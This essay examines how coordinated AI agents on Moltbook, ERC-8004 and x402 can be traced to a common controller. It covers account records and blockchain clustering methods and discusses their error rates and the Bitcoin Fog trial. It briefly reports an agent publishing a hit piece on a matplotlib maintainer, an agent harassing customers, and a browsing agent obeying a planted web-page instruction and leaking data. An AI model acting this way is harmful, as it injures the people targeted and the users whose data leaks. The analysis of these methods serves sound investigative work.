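# Tracing Coordinated AI Agents to a Common Controller Through Payments, Accounts and Infrastructure

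## What it means to trace many agents to one controller

Moltbook is an internet forum whose members are AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act by themselves, in this case by posting, commenting and voting. People may read the forum, but its rules leave the writing to the agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026, and within days the site was advertising 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud-security firm Wiz, puts the number of human owners at only about 17,000, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz found this number in the site's database, which anyone could read with a key that sat in the code of its web page.

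Tracing agents to a common controller means trying to learn that second number, or part of it, without access to an exposed database. The controller is the person or organisation that deploys a set of agents and can direct or stop them. Tracing relies on traces, which are the records left when someone obtains or uses a resource, for example by making a payment, logging in or renting a server. It matters wherever people count agents as if each had a separate controller, as in votes, product reviews or customer figures. Security researchers call identities that one controller runs but presents as independent Sybil identities. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats them as an open problem for agents. Some systems for humans check that each account belongs to a distinct body or a distinct place in a social network, but agents have neither, because they are software that anyone can copy at almost no cost.

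Moltbook's agents could be traced to their owners directly, because owners claimed agents by posting on the social network X and the site kept a table of owners with their email addresses and X handles. The figure of 88 agents per owner needs some care because it is an average. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Gal Nagli, the security firm's head of threat exposure, had directed his own agent to register a million users. If the 1.5 million total includes that million, his registrations make up two thirds of it and the other owners average about 29 agents each. A registered agent also doesn't necessarily have a verified owner. In June 2026 the site listed 2.9 million registered agents and about 207,000 human-verified ones.

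Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes a Meta vice-president describing the purchase as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry shows who controls each agent when owners register honestly, but it is much less useful for identifying a controller who wants to appear to be many separate owners.

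*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied the same forum without the owner table, which made shared ownership harder to identify. The study searched a public archive covering nine days and 27,269 agents for names built on one pattern, agents active at the same hours and duplicated text, and it flagged 3,734 agents (13.7%) as showing signs of shared ownership. Some of these are hard to doubt: one identical message for minting a crypto token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. But the method would miss an owner who varied the names and wording, and it could group strangers who had copied the same template, so the true share could be higher or lower than 13.7%.

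*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li 2026) examines four accounts that together wrote about 32% of all comments in the first part of the data. On the 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and nearly all their activity fell on a single day. Li concludes that one person ran all four, but concedes that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is evidence against a single operator unless that operator deliberately varied the prompts. The timing is probably better evidence than the text, because a language model can easily produce varied text. But the timing isn't conclusive either. Zhang and colleagues found that the median post on Moltbook drew its first comment within 16 seconds, so unrelated bots watching the same feed will often comment close together. Chance is a less likely explanation for four accounts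 becoming active and then going quiet on the same day.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Tracing many agents to one controller raises three questions: whether the agents share a controller, who the controller is, and whether the controller intended what the agents did. Evidence that answers one of these often does not help answer the others.

An investigator can establish that a set of agents shares a controller without knowing who the controller is. Li's four accounts may well belong to one person, but nobody outside knows who that person is. To name the controller, an investigator needs a record that ties the set to someone with a legal identity, and many services hold no such record. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that some logins lead only to a pseudonymous internet user. Even a perfect chain of records from an agent to a named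 person would not establish intent, because it would not show what that person had asked the agent to do.

An operator's admission to running an agent may leave open who the operator is and whether they ordered what the agent did, as a case from early 2026 shows. An agent under the name MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. A maintainer turned the code down, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. The maintainer's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the operator later came forward anonymously, so he could communicate with the controller but did not know their name. The operator denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand, and described routinely giving very short replies, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction,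 a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. These are the estimates of the attack's target, and he had little evidence to refine them, since the only activity log he could see was the public one on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality, which contained the line "Don't stand down". *When Agents Talk* (2026) says such human-written files determine what a Moltbook agent believes and how it behaves, and warns against reading harmful posts as the agent's own intent. That seems right as a default, but it fits the Rathbun case less well, because the standard version of the file contains text inviting the agent to edit it, and the operator claimed not to know when that line was added.

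Operators cause harm without meaning to often enough that *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole scheme around the distinction between malicious and non-malicious operators. In one of its examples, an agent told to reduce cancellations learns that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers. In another, a browsing agent follows an instruction somebody planted on a web page and starts leaking data. In both cases, a trace would lead to the operator's account, just as it would for a fraudster.

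Li tried to infer human steering from the timing of agents' posts. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes them on a schedule, so evenly spaced posts suggest that nobody is prompting the agent by hand. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean, and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The main check on this measure used a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new credentials, but the paper's accounts of the result conflict. Li writes in one passage that the irregular agents returned first because their owners were at hand to log them in again, and in another that the regular agents did because they needed no reconfiguring. Even if the measure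 does detect human prompting, it does not show that a person ordered any particular post.

### Keys, accounts and ledgers

Most capable agents send their requests over the internet to a language model run by a model provider, a company that sells access to the model. Each request carries an API key, a long secret string that identifies the customer account to charge. Anyone who has the key can use it. The agent's own program often runs on a rented computer, and the renter has a cloud account with the hosting company that includes a login, a payment method and a list of machines. Every machine connects to the internet from an IP address, a number that the services it contacts can log.

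API keys, login tokens and IP addresses are weaker identifiers than they look. Chan and colleagues note that the keys and tokens work only within one service, so they cannot connect an agent's activity on one site with its activity on another. IP addresses can change, and several users can share one.

Account and payment records can also point to the wrong person. Suppose Ana directs thirty agents. The agents access their model with an API key she got from Ben, who opened the account, and the card on file belongs to Ben's employer. The provider's log leads to Ben and the card statement leads to his employer, but neither record shows Ana, the controller. This doesn't require an elaborate scheme. Wiz found working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text, in private messages between Moltbook agents. Responsibility can also be spread across several parties. Chan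 and colleagues observe that when an employee runs an agent at work, the managers who review its actions and the company may each bear some of it.

Agents that pay for things may leave a different sort of record, one kept on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers hold identical copies of, and anyone can read the ledgers of the large public networks. An address is an identifier on the ledger that can hold and send funds. Anyone can create one for free without giving a name, and a single wallet may manage thousands. A transaction is a signed instruction to move funds between addresses, and it stays on the ledger permanently once the network accepts it. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, which are tokens that their issuer aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

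Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two best-known blockchains, record ownership differently, so an investigator gets different clues from each. Bitcoin's ledger lists separate coins of arbitrary size rather than balances. Each coin comes from an earlier transaction and is tied to an address, and a payment uses up whole coins and creates new ones. Someone who has coins of 0.5 and 0.3 bitcoin and owes 0.7 has to spend both. The transaction creates a coin of 0.7 for the seller and one of slightly under 0.1 as change, often at a new address belonging to the payer, and the small remainder goes to the network as a fee. The two original coins may have been at addresses that seemed unrelated, but the public record now shows them being spent in the same transaction.

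Ethereum's ledger works more like a bank's, with a running balance for each address. A payment of 0.7 lowers one balance and raises another. An ordinary payment has one sender, no coins to combine and no change, so an investigator has to look for other signs, such as where an address first got its money.

The main system for agent payments uses account balances of this second kind. In x402, a protocol by which software pays for a web request, the seller's server answers a request with a price, the agent signs an authorisation for that amount, and a company called the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million such payments over 280 days on Base, a network that follows Ethereum's design. The payments totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. Every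 payment is public, but none contains a field for the controller. The formal sender of each transaction is the facilitator, so anyone who took formal senders to be the payers would attribute all the payments to 129 facilitator addresses and miss the 491,587 addresses that paid.

### Who holds which record

The traces of a single agent usually lie with several parties, and most of those parties can search only their own records.

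| Holder | What the records typically contain | Who can search them |
|---|---|---|
| Public blockchain | Addresses, amounts and times of every transaction | Anyone |
| Model provider | Text and time of each model call, with the customer account | The provider |
| Cloud host | Customer account, rented machines, IP addresses, billing | The host |
| Card network and card-issuing bank | Card, merchant, amount, time; the bank also has the cardholder's name | The network and the bank |
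| Crypto exchange | Deposits and withdrawals, with a legal identity where the exchange checks one | The exchange |
| Platform where the agent acts | Accounts, logins, contact details, private messages | The platform; outsiders see only what is public |

Police and courts can compel the private holders to hand records over, one holder at a time.

The hope of tracing agents through these records comes from blockchain forensics, where investigators group addresses into clusters. They link two addresses when they see a pattern that usually means one owner. If one address in a cluster transacts with an exchange that has checked its customer's identity, investigators can attribute the whole cluster to that customer. With agents, they would also group API keys, cards and servers, and one identified account could reveal who controls the whole fleet.

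The analogy is limited mainly by access. Anyone can search a public ledger and repeat the search to check a result. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) used the ledger alone to measure how ownership is concentrated in ERC-8004, a public register that stores each agent's identity as a token in a wallet. They calculated that the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents registered on Ethereum and 54.9% of those on Base. Measuring this at Moltbook required an exposed database.

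Wallets do not always correspond one-to-one with controllers. Part of that concentration comes from platforms that register agents for many users, which makes separate controllers look like one. It is just as possible for one controller to look like many. On a third network, BNB Smart Chain, ownership looked fairly even, with the top 1% holding 12.1%, but Xiong and colleagues flagged 59.2% of the wallets that reviewed agents there as coordinated Sybil identities. Reviewers and owners are different groups, but the figure is a reason not to assume that evenly spread wallets belong to independent people.

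Most of the evidence that would tie an agent to its controller is in private logs, so outsiders cannot attempt such a calculation. Chocron and colleagues describe a resulting gap in what each side can observe. The agent's victim sees messages and network traffic. The model provider sees the calls to the model and the account behind them, but not what the agent did with the answers. Neither can make the link alone, as in the 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, where OpenAI had to match the attack to one of its own evaluations. Chocron and colleagues grant that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, server logs, financial trails and legal process, but they worry about the volume of cases, since every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

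If a controller runs an agent's model on their own hardware, no model provider has logs of what the agent did. A controller who buys access to models can split it among several providers. MJ Rathbun's operator did this, switching between models so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing.

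## How Bitcoin addresses are grouped by owner

When a Bitcoin payment spends coins from several addresses, the public ledger lists those addresses together, and investigators assume that they belong to one owner. This is called the common-input rule, co-spending or the multi-input heuristic. Police and analysis firms start most of their clustering with this rule.

Each address has a private key, a secret number needed to spend the coins there. A payment needs a valid signature, made with the matching key, for every coin it spends. People rarely share private keys, because anyone who has the key can take the money. So if one payment carries valid signatures for five addresses, a single person probably held all five keys. Bitcoin's original white paper already mentioned this idea, as Schwinger notes in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (2024).

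The signatures show only that the keyholders cooperated. Each coin has its own signature, so several strangers can sign for their own coins and combine them in one transaction without revealing their keys. Services called CoinJoins arrange this. The rule is therefore based on usual practice, in which ordinary wallet software collects coins only from its own user.

*Cryptocurrency Network Analysis* (2025), a review of the field, credits the rule's use for clustering to Fergal Reid and Martin Harrigan, among others. In *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System* (2011), Reid and Harrigan applied it to the whole ledger up to July 2011. They linked any two addresses that had funded the same transaction and counted each connected group as one user. This reduced about 1.25 million addresses to about 880,000 users. The reduction was modest because most addresses had never funded a transaction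 with another, so the rule could not group them. The grouping still helped Reid and Harrigan study an alleged theft of 25,000 bitcoins, then worth about half a million dollars.

### Chaining the links together

Programs usually build the groups with an algorithm called union-find. Each address has a pointer to an address in its group, and one address in each group, the representative, points to itself. The "find" step follows the pointers from an address to its representative. The "union" step finds the representatives of two addresses and, if they differ, makes one point to the other. For each transaction, the program runs "union" on the first input address and each of the other input addresses.

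Here is the algorithm working through four transactions among six addresses.

| Input addresses | What the algorithm does | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Every address points to itself | {A} {B} {C} {D} {E} {F} |
| {A, B} | Points B to A | {A, B} {C} {D} {E} {F} |
| {B, C} | Finds that A represents B, and points C to A | {A, B, C} {D} {E} {F} |
| {D, E} | Points E to D | {A, B, C} {D, E} {F} |
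| {C, D, F} | Finds that A represents C, and points D and F to A | {A, B, C, D, E, F} |

A and C never fund the same transaction, but the method groups them because each has been spent with B. This chaining makes the method powerful, but it also means one mistake can spread. Suppose the last transaction was a joint payment by three strangers, who own C, D and F. The algorithm would assign all six addresses to one owner, including A and E, which had no part in the joint payment.

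The finished grouping doesn't show which link was bad, because union-find doesn't record why addresses were grouped. An analyst who later learns that the joint payment involved strangers has to leave it out and run the procedure again. One computer can rerun it on the entire ledger because, with two standard shortcuts, the running time grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

### Following the change

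The common-input rule never applies to an owner who always spends one coin at a time. But if an analyst can tell which of a payment's outputs, the new coins it creates, is the change, they can add that coin's address to the payer's cluster. The ledger doesn't label change, and picking the wrong output merges the seller's addresses into the payer's cluster. Mistakes therefore tend to group people who do business with each other.

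The best-known change rule comes from *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues. The rule treats an output as change if its address has never appeared on the ledger before and the addresses of all the other outputs have. It does not apply if any output goes back to an input address, or if the transaction pays out newly mined coins. The rule relied on the wallet software of the time, which created a new address for change without the user having to know.

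Change rules matter most for peeling chains. Someone with a coin of 100 bitcoin pays out 2 and receives 98 at a new address, then pays out 3 from there and receives 95 at another new address, and continues this way, perhaps for hundreds of steps. Every transaction has a single input, so the common-input rule cannot link the addresses. An analyst who identifies the change at each step can follow the large remainder down the chain and note who received each small payment, or peel. Meiklejohn and colleagues followed three chains for 100 steps each, starting from a large address associated with the drug market Silk Road. Of the 300 peels, 54 went to exchanges, which may know their customers' names.

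Following a long chain requires a very reliable rule, though. If an analyst mistakes a payment for change, every later step traces a stranger's money. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is about 37%.

George Kappos and colleagues, in *How to Peel a Million* (2022), built a rule for deciding which output continues one of these chains. The rule uses regularities in transaction format, which differs between wallet programs but tends to stay the same along a chain that one program produces. They then used the chains to enlarge existing common-input clusters and to check them, since a chain that runs between two parts of a cluster is additional evidence that those parts belong together.

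### Measuring accuracy without knowing the owners

Bitcoin addresses carry no names, which is why people want to cluster them and also why high-quality ownership labels are hard to get. Researchers have found several substitutes for a list of true owners, but each misses something different.

Meiklejohn and colleagues labelled addresses by making 344 transactions with exchanges, mining pools, wallet services, shops and gambling sites. When they deposited money at an exchange, it gave them one of its own addresses, and when they withdrew money, they could see which address had sent it. They labelled 1,070 addresses this way, and by applying each label to the other addresses in its cluster, they could name about 1.8 million.

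A one-time change address should receive money only once, so to estimate how often their change rule was wrong, they counted how many addresses it had marked as change later received money again. The estimated error rate was 13%. Most of the apparent mistakes came from a dice-gambling site that paid winnings back to the address a bet came from, and excluding those reduced the rate to about 1%. Waiting a week before labeling an address as change, in case it received more money, reduced the rate further to 0.17%.

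Despite an estimated error rate of only 0.17%, the clustering put 1.6 million addresses into one giant cluster that contained the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment processor BitPay and Silk Road. The researchers knew these were separate businesses only because they had bought from them or otherwise labelled them, and they had to restrict the rule further to break the cluster up. I think this is the most important result in this literature for anyone who wants to use a quoted error rate. A low error rate per link doesn't guarantee accurate clusters, because union-find chains links together, so one wrong link can merge two owners' clusters. The 0.17% was also a lower bound, since a wrongly marked address that never received money again would not count as a mistake.

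Measuring how many links the common-input rule misses requires a complete list of somebody's addresses. Jonas Nick, in *Data-Driven De-Anonymization in Bitcoin* (2015), got such lists for 37,585 wallets through a flaw in how lightweight wallet programs requested their transactions from other computers. Starting from one address, the rule recovered on average about 69% of a wallet's addresses. It missed nearly a third even though these were ordinary users, not people trying to hide a fleet of agents.

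Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, used data from Bitcoin's first seven years to study why such a simple rule works. They attribute it mostly to users' behaviour. People reuse addresses, which gives each address more chances to appear beside another. They also merge coins in transactions when they could have avoided it. Clusters then grow gradually, and a few very large ones, typically services, sit at the centre of the network and transact with almost everyone. Bitcoin's design doesn't require any of this, so a rule that worked well on the users of 2015 may not work as well on software that handles its coins more carefully.

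*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) has the most detailed measurements of change rules. Sometimes a payer later spends an output together with coins from the payer's known addresses, which reveals that the output was change. Möser and Narayanan collected transactions of this kind from the ledger and tested how often each rule would have picked the right output. The last column below is calculated from their rates, assuming one change output and one payment output per transaction.

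| Clue that an output is change | Picks the change | Picks the payment | Share of picks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other output is a round amount (loosest setting) | 46.7% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Its next transaction uses the lock-time setting in the same way | 30.7% | 0.3% | 1% |
| It is smaller than any input, so the payer would not have needed that input to pay it | 30.6% | 2.6% | 8% |
| Its next transaction has the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% | 31% |

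One clue is lock time, a field that sets the earliest moment at which the network may accept a transaction. No single clue settles even half of the cases, and the clues vary greatly in reliability, so Möser and Narayanan trained a model to combine them. They also changed union-find, the grouping algorithm, so that if a transaction appears to pay one party and return change to another, it does not later put those two parties in the same cluster. This prevents some of the giant merges that Meiklejohn and colleagues encountered.

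Their answer key has weaknesses that are hard to avoid. It relies on the common-input rule, so it includes that rule's mistakes. It also covers only payers who eventually revealed that their addresses were linked, and they may well be less careful than the rest.

Many studies instead use WalletExplorer, a website that lists the addresses of known services. *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023) describes it as a widely used ground truth and also uses it. But WalletExplorer groups addresses by co-spending, so a study that scores the common-input rule against its lists is largely comparing the rule with itself. The 2023 study's rules also used transactions still waiting to enter the ledger, for which no labelled data existed. The study supported these rules with three labelled cases and the argument that the rules were strict.

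The common-input rule may link few of an owner's addresses when the owner is a professional. *Bitcoin Battle* (2025) examined 984 addresses that messages embedded in Bitcoin transactions attributed to three Russian intelligence agencies, the GRU, SVR and FSB. The rule grouped these addresses into 879 clusters, making only 105 joins. If the attributions are right, it made three organisations look like hundreds of owners. No cluster contained addresses from two agencies, which is reassuring about false merges, although so few joins left little opportunity for one.

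More recent work tries to correct the clusters with machine learning. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) takes transactions in which independent labels show whether pairs of addresses belong to the same entity, and extracts the part of the ledger around each one. It compares three approaches: the standard rules, a neural network that groups addresses by their position in the payment graph, and a hybrid in which the network corrects the rules' clusters. A method scores a point for each labelled pair it correctly joins or separates, with at most five pairs per extract so that a few transactions with many pairs don't dominate. These scores make the methods easy to compare, but each test covers only a small part of the ledger. It could therefore miss a false merge caused by a long chain of links elsewhere on the ledger, which is how Mt. Gox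 and Silk Road ended up in the same cluster.

### The Bitcoin Fog case

In 2023 and 2024, a United States court had to decide how far to trust clusters whose error rate nobody had recorded. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer, or service that pools many users' coins so that deposits are hard to match to withdrawals. Their experts used Reactor, a program from the analysis firm Chainalysis, to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024).

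Reactor linked addresses using three kinds of evidence. The first was co-spending. The second was transaction behaviour. Chainalysis made test transactions with a service, looked for peculiarities such as the size of the transaction data or the use of lock time, and clustered other addresses that showed the same pattern. The third was information from outside the ledger, such as leaked data, court documents and address lists from exchanges.

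The defence called this "junk science" and a black box, objecting that not all of the methods had been peer reviewed and that nobody had reported their false positive rates. CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023) reports that Chainalysis's own witness, Elizabeth Bisbee, could not give the court statistical error rates for Reactor and said she knew of no peer-reviewed papers on its accuracy.

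Under the Daubert standard, a federal judge screens expert testimony for reliability before a jury hears it. The judge considers whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate and whether specialists generally accept it, but need not treat these as a checklist. Judge Randolph Moss heard the experts in the summer of 2023 and explained his decision in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). He agreed with the defence that some of the methods had no peer review and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors, but he admitted the evidence because he found substantial support for the view that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, too cautious.

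Some of that support is stronger than the rest. Luke Scholl, an FBI analyst, testified that exchanges' answers to subpoenas routinely confirmed Reactor's attributions. Those answers check the attributions against records outside the ledger, but no one had tallied them, so they could not provide an accuracy rate. In a confidential matter, a cooperating defendant's review of a set of clustered addresses found an accuracy of 99.9146%. That leaves about one address in 1,170 unconfirmed, which is slightly at odds with Bisbee's testimony that she knew of no false positives. Such a review also cannot reveal addresses the software missed, because it covers only those already grouped.

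The FBI also ran undercover transactions through Bitcoin Fog and traced five of its addresses by hand. Schwinger reports that Reactor had identified four of the five and had left out the other because of its cautious settings. The manual tracing provided an independent check on Reactor, but five addresses are far too few to estimate how often it misses addresses. Software that missed half of all addresses would still find at least four out of five about 19% of the time.

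It mattered to Moss that others could reproduce the results. Software from a competing firm produced similar though not identical clusters, and he observed that a person could check co-spending links against the public ledger with pencil and paper. The defence's expert, who worked for a rival analysis firm, agreed that co-spending was highly reliable but called the behavioural fingerprint "error-prone". Moss discounted that criticism because her employer was developing a competing version. That is a fair reason to doubt the criticism, but it doesn't show how often the fingerprint is wrong. The evidence in the ruling is much stronger for co-spending than for the fingerprint.

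Fortune (2024) reports that Mastercard, which owned the rival firm, withdrew this defence witness's testimony in February 2024, saying the data behind it was "unverifiable and unauditable". Sterlingov's lawyers replied that they had the same complaint about blockchain analysis in general.

The case also involved a dispute over who could inspect the methods. Moss was wary of giving Sterlingov himself the details of the clustering rules. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he said that every disclosure of how investigators cluster transactions raises the stakes in a contest with people who want to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but keeping the rules secret prevents outsiders from measuring their accuracy.

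The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and he was sentenced to 12 years and six months. Besides clusters, the evidence included forum posts, IP address analysis and material found in his possession. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the forensic evidence was circumstantial, as Keely (2025) reports in *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*. The appeal hearing dealt mainly with whether prosecutors had enough evidence that Bitcoin Fog operated in Washington, D.C., according to index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Tests DOJ Theory*. The appeals court upheld the conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* summarises the ruling as finding the forensic evidence reliable enough to link Sterlingov to the service. That summary concerns the link between a service and a person, which IP addresses helped to establish, so citing the ruling as approval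 of every clustering rule in Reactor would overstate it.

### From addresses to agents

The inference from shared signing power to shared control is the part that carries over to AI agents. If one private key signs payments for thirty agents, or if thirty agents' addresses repeatedly fund the same Bitcoin transactions, someone can move all of that money. That is good evidence of a common controller when controllers hold their own keys. Theft is an exception because a stolen key still produces valid signatures, so *Bitcoin Battle* had to remove transactions that it attributed to wallet hackers.

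The inference fails much more often when a wallet service holds the keys. An exchange may keep the coins of thousands of customers together and pay their withdrawals from the common pool. The common-input rule then correctly finds a single keyholder, the exchange. This was no problem for most of the work described here, because the investigators were looking for the services themselves: Mt. Gox, Silk Road and Bitcoin Fog. But someone tracing agents usually wants to find the service's customer. If thirty unrelated people each run an agent with a wallet from the same company, and the company pools their coins, the common-input rule will put all thirty agents in one cluster, and only the company's records can separate them.

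## How agents' wallets are linked through their funding

The common-input rule can't link addresses on Ethereum and similar networks, where agents make most of their payments, because an ordinary payment there has only one sender. Victor (2020) noted that no existing rule applied directly to Ethereum's account balances, and proposed several that do. Investigators now look mainly at where an address got its first money, where its money ends up, and whether it behaves like other addresses.

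The first-funder rule relies on Ethereum's network fee, called gas, which the sender of every transaction pays in ether, the network's own currency. A new address has no ether, so it can't send anything until somebody gives it some, and that first transfer stays on the ledger. If one address sent the first ether to forty new addresses, one person probably set up all forty. But people also receive their first ether from friends, employers and, very often, exchanges.

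Another rule links wallets through deposit addresses. An exchange gives each customer an address to pay into, so that it knows whom to credit, and then moves the money to its main wallet. Exchanges don't publish these addresses, so an investigator has to infer them from the forwarding. *Tutela* (2022), which presents a tool for checking privacy on Ethereum, classes an address as a probable deposit address if it receives a sum and soon passes on almost the same sum to a known exchange wallet. The usual limits, taken from Victor, are a difference of 0.01 ether and a delay of 3,200 blocks, which was about half a day.

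Suppose address A sends 2 ether to address D, and an hour later D sends 1.999 ether to an exchange's main wallet. Address B then sends 5 ether to D. The rule groups A and B because the exchange would credit both sums to the same customer. *Tutela* treats whether D is really a deposit address as the rule's only source of uncertainty. That seems too generous to the rule, because people can pay into an account that isn't theirs. If an agent's controller has buyers pay straight into an exchange account, the rule will group the buyers together.

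According to *Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (2022), Victor's other rules use token authorisations, which let one address spend another's tokens, and airdrops, which give away tokens to many addresses at once. Someone who has claimed an airdrop with fifty addresses usually wants the tokens in one place, and transferring them there links the fifty addresses. Agents whose earnings all end up at one address can be linked the same way, unless that address belongs to a service that collects for many people.

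### What an x402 payment leaves on the ledger

Whether the first-funder rule works on an agent's wallet depends on who pays the gas. An x402 payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks a seller's server for something, such as a piece of market data.
2. The server replies with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms, including the price and the address to pay.
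3. The agent signs an authorisation that states the payer, the recipient, the amount, the period in which it is valid and a one-time number that prevents anyone from using it twice. It then repeats the request with the authorisation attached. Signing happens off the ledger and costs nothing.
4. The facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to the stablecoin's contract, the program on the blockchain that keeps the token's balances. The facilitator pays the gas.
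5. The contract moves the money and records two events. One contains the payer and the one-time number, and the other contains the payer, the recipient and the amount.

A wallet that only makes x402 payments never needs ether. An investigator looking for the wallet's first ether may find none and have to look for the first stablecoins it received instead. Ling and colleagues do this, building their funding graph entirely from transfers of USDC, the dollar stablecoin that nearly all x402 payments use.

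Token transfers need more care than transfers of ether, because anyone can create a token and give it a familiar name. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) examines 20 wallets that submitted nine out of ten payments on Base. Almost all of their apparent funders were fake, because scammers had sent the wallets counterfeit stablecoins from addresses that resembled real ones. After excluding the counterfeits, Bitquery found that a single funder had paid all 20 wallets in the same instalments, to within a rounding error. It concluded that the wallets were one system, but could not tell whose.

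The ledger also doesn't show which payments used x402. The request and reply happen on the web, and the transfer looks like any other that one party signs and another submits. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that a known facilitator had submitted. Without that restriction, their total for Base would have been $772 million instead of $44 million.

### Testing the first-funder rule on a register of agents

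Xiong and colleagues' study of the ERC-8004 register is the largest published use of the first-funder rule on agents. The register has one part for agents' identities and another for reviews of them. The study covers every entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the register's launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents. Most are placeholders. Only 3% of the registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

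| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents registered several at a time | 48.3% | under 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Wallets that reviewed agents | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

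Creating agents in batches helps explain why the top 1% of wallets own more than half of the agents on Ethereum and Base. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents. Platforms can also contribute. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. This helps explain the concentration only if the ownership figures count the wallet that first received each agent.

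Ownership on BSC is more even, but this doesn't show that the owners are independent. One description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent", appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BSC, where it accounts for about half of the agents. One controller with many wallets could have registered them, or a popular platform could have supplied the same default text to thousands of users. Tracing who funded the owners' wallets might help show which explanation is right, but Xiong and colleagues traced funding only for the reviewers' wallets.

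The method suits reviewers because they must send each review as a transaction and pay gas for it, typically about 5 cents on Ethereum and a quarter of a cent on Base. The register blocks reviews of an agent from its owner's address, but the owner can get around this with a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked up which address had sent each reviewer its first gas money. If that funder was also a reviewer, they looked up its funder too, and continued to the root of the funding tree. They treated reviewers with a common root as one candidate group, and joined groups across chains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one chain.

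This flagged about 454 wallets on Ethereum, 45 on BSC and 2,784 on Base, shown as shares in the table. These figures are weak evidence about agents that pay through x402, because only 6.2% of the Base reviewers had ever made a signed USDC payment of the kind x402 uses.

A more basic problem is that the rule, as described, would count two strangers as coordinated if both had withdrawn from the same exchange before reviewing an agent. Many people buy their first ether at an exchange and withdraw it to a new address. The exchange pays these withdrawals from a hot wallet, which it keeps online, so that wallet is the first funder of thousands of strangers. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) because they regard these as infrastructure. But a hot wallet is usually an ordinary address with a private key, and neither the main text nor the appendices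 describe any step that removes exchanges' ordinary addresses.

Excluding contracts can also hide real groups. In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues describe 80 wallets on Base that one address funded through a contract. Each wallet wrote exactly ten reviews, for ten agents, all with a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. This is among the study's most convincing evidence of common control, but the main rule would not have linked the wallets because their first funder was a contract. The flagged shares could therefore be too high or too low.

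Excluding exchanges as funders would weaken some of the findings more than others. On BSC, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of all reviews on that chain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of them and wrote 6,295 reviews in their busiest 24 hours. Twenty unrelated exchange customers would be unlikely to do that, so the finding that coordinated wallets wrote most of BSC's reviews seems well supported, even if the 59.2% figure for reviewers is wrong. On Ethereum, the example group has only nine reviewers and 90 reviews, so most of the flagged wallets there lack similar evidence. The 90.6% figure for Base is also hard to assess without knowing who the largest funders were. Checking them against public lists of exchange addresses would resolve much of the uncertainty.

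### Why payments often can't be tied to one agent

Xiong and colleagues also wanted to check whether reviewers had paid the agents they reviewed, but they usually could not tell which agent a payment was for. Several agents may list the same payout wallet, and a payment to that wallet does not show which of them earned it.

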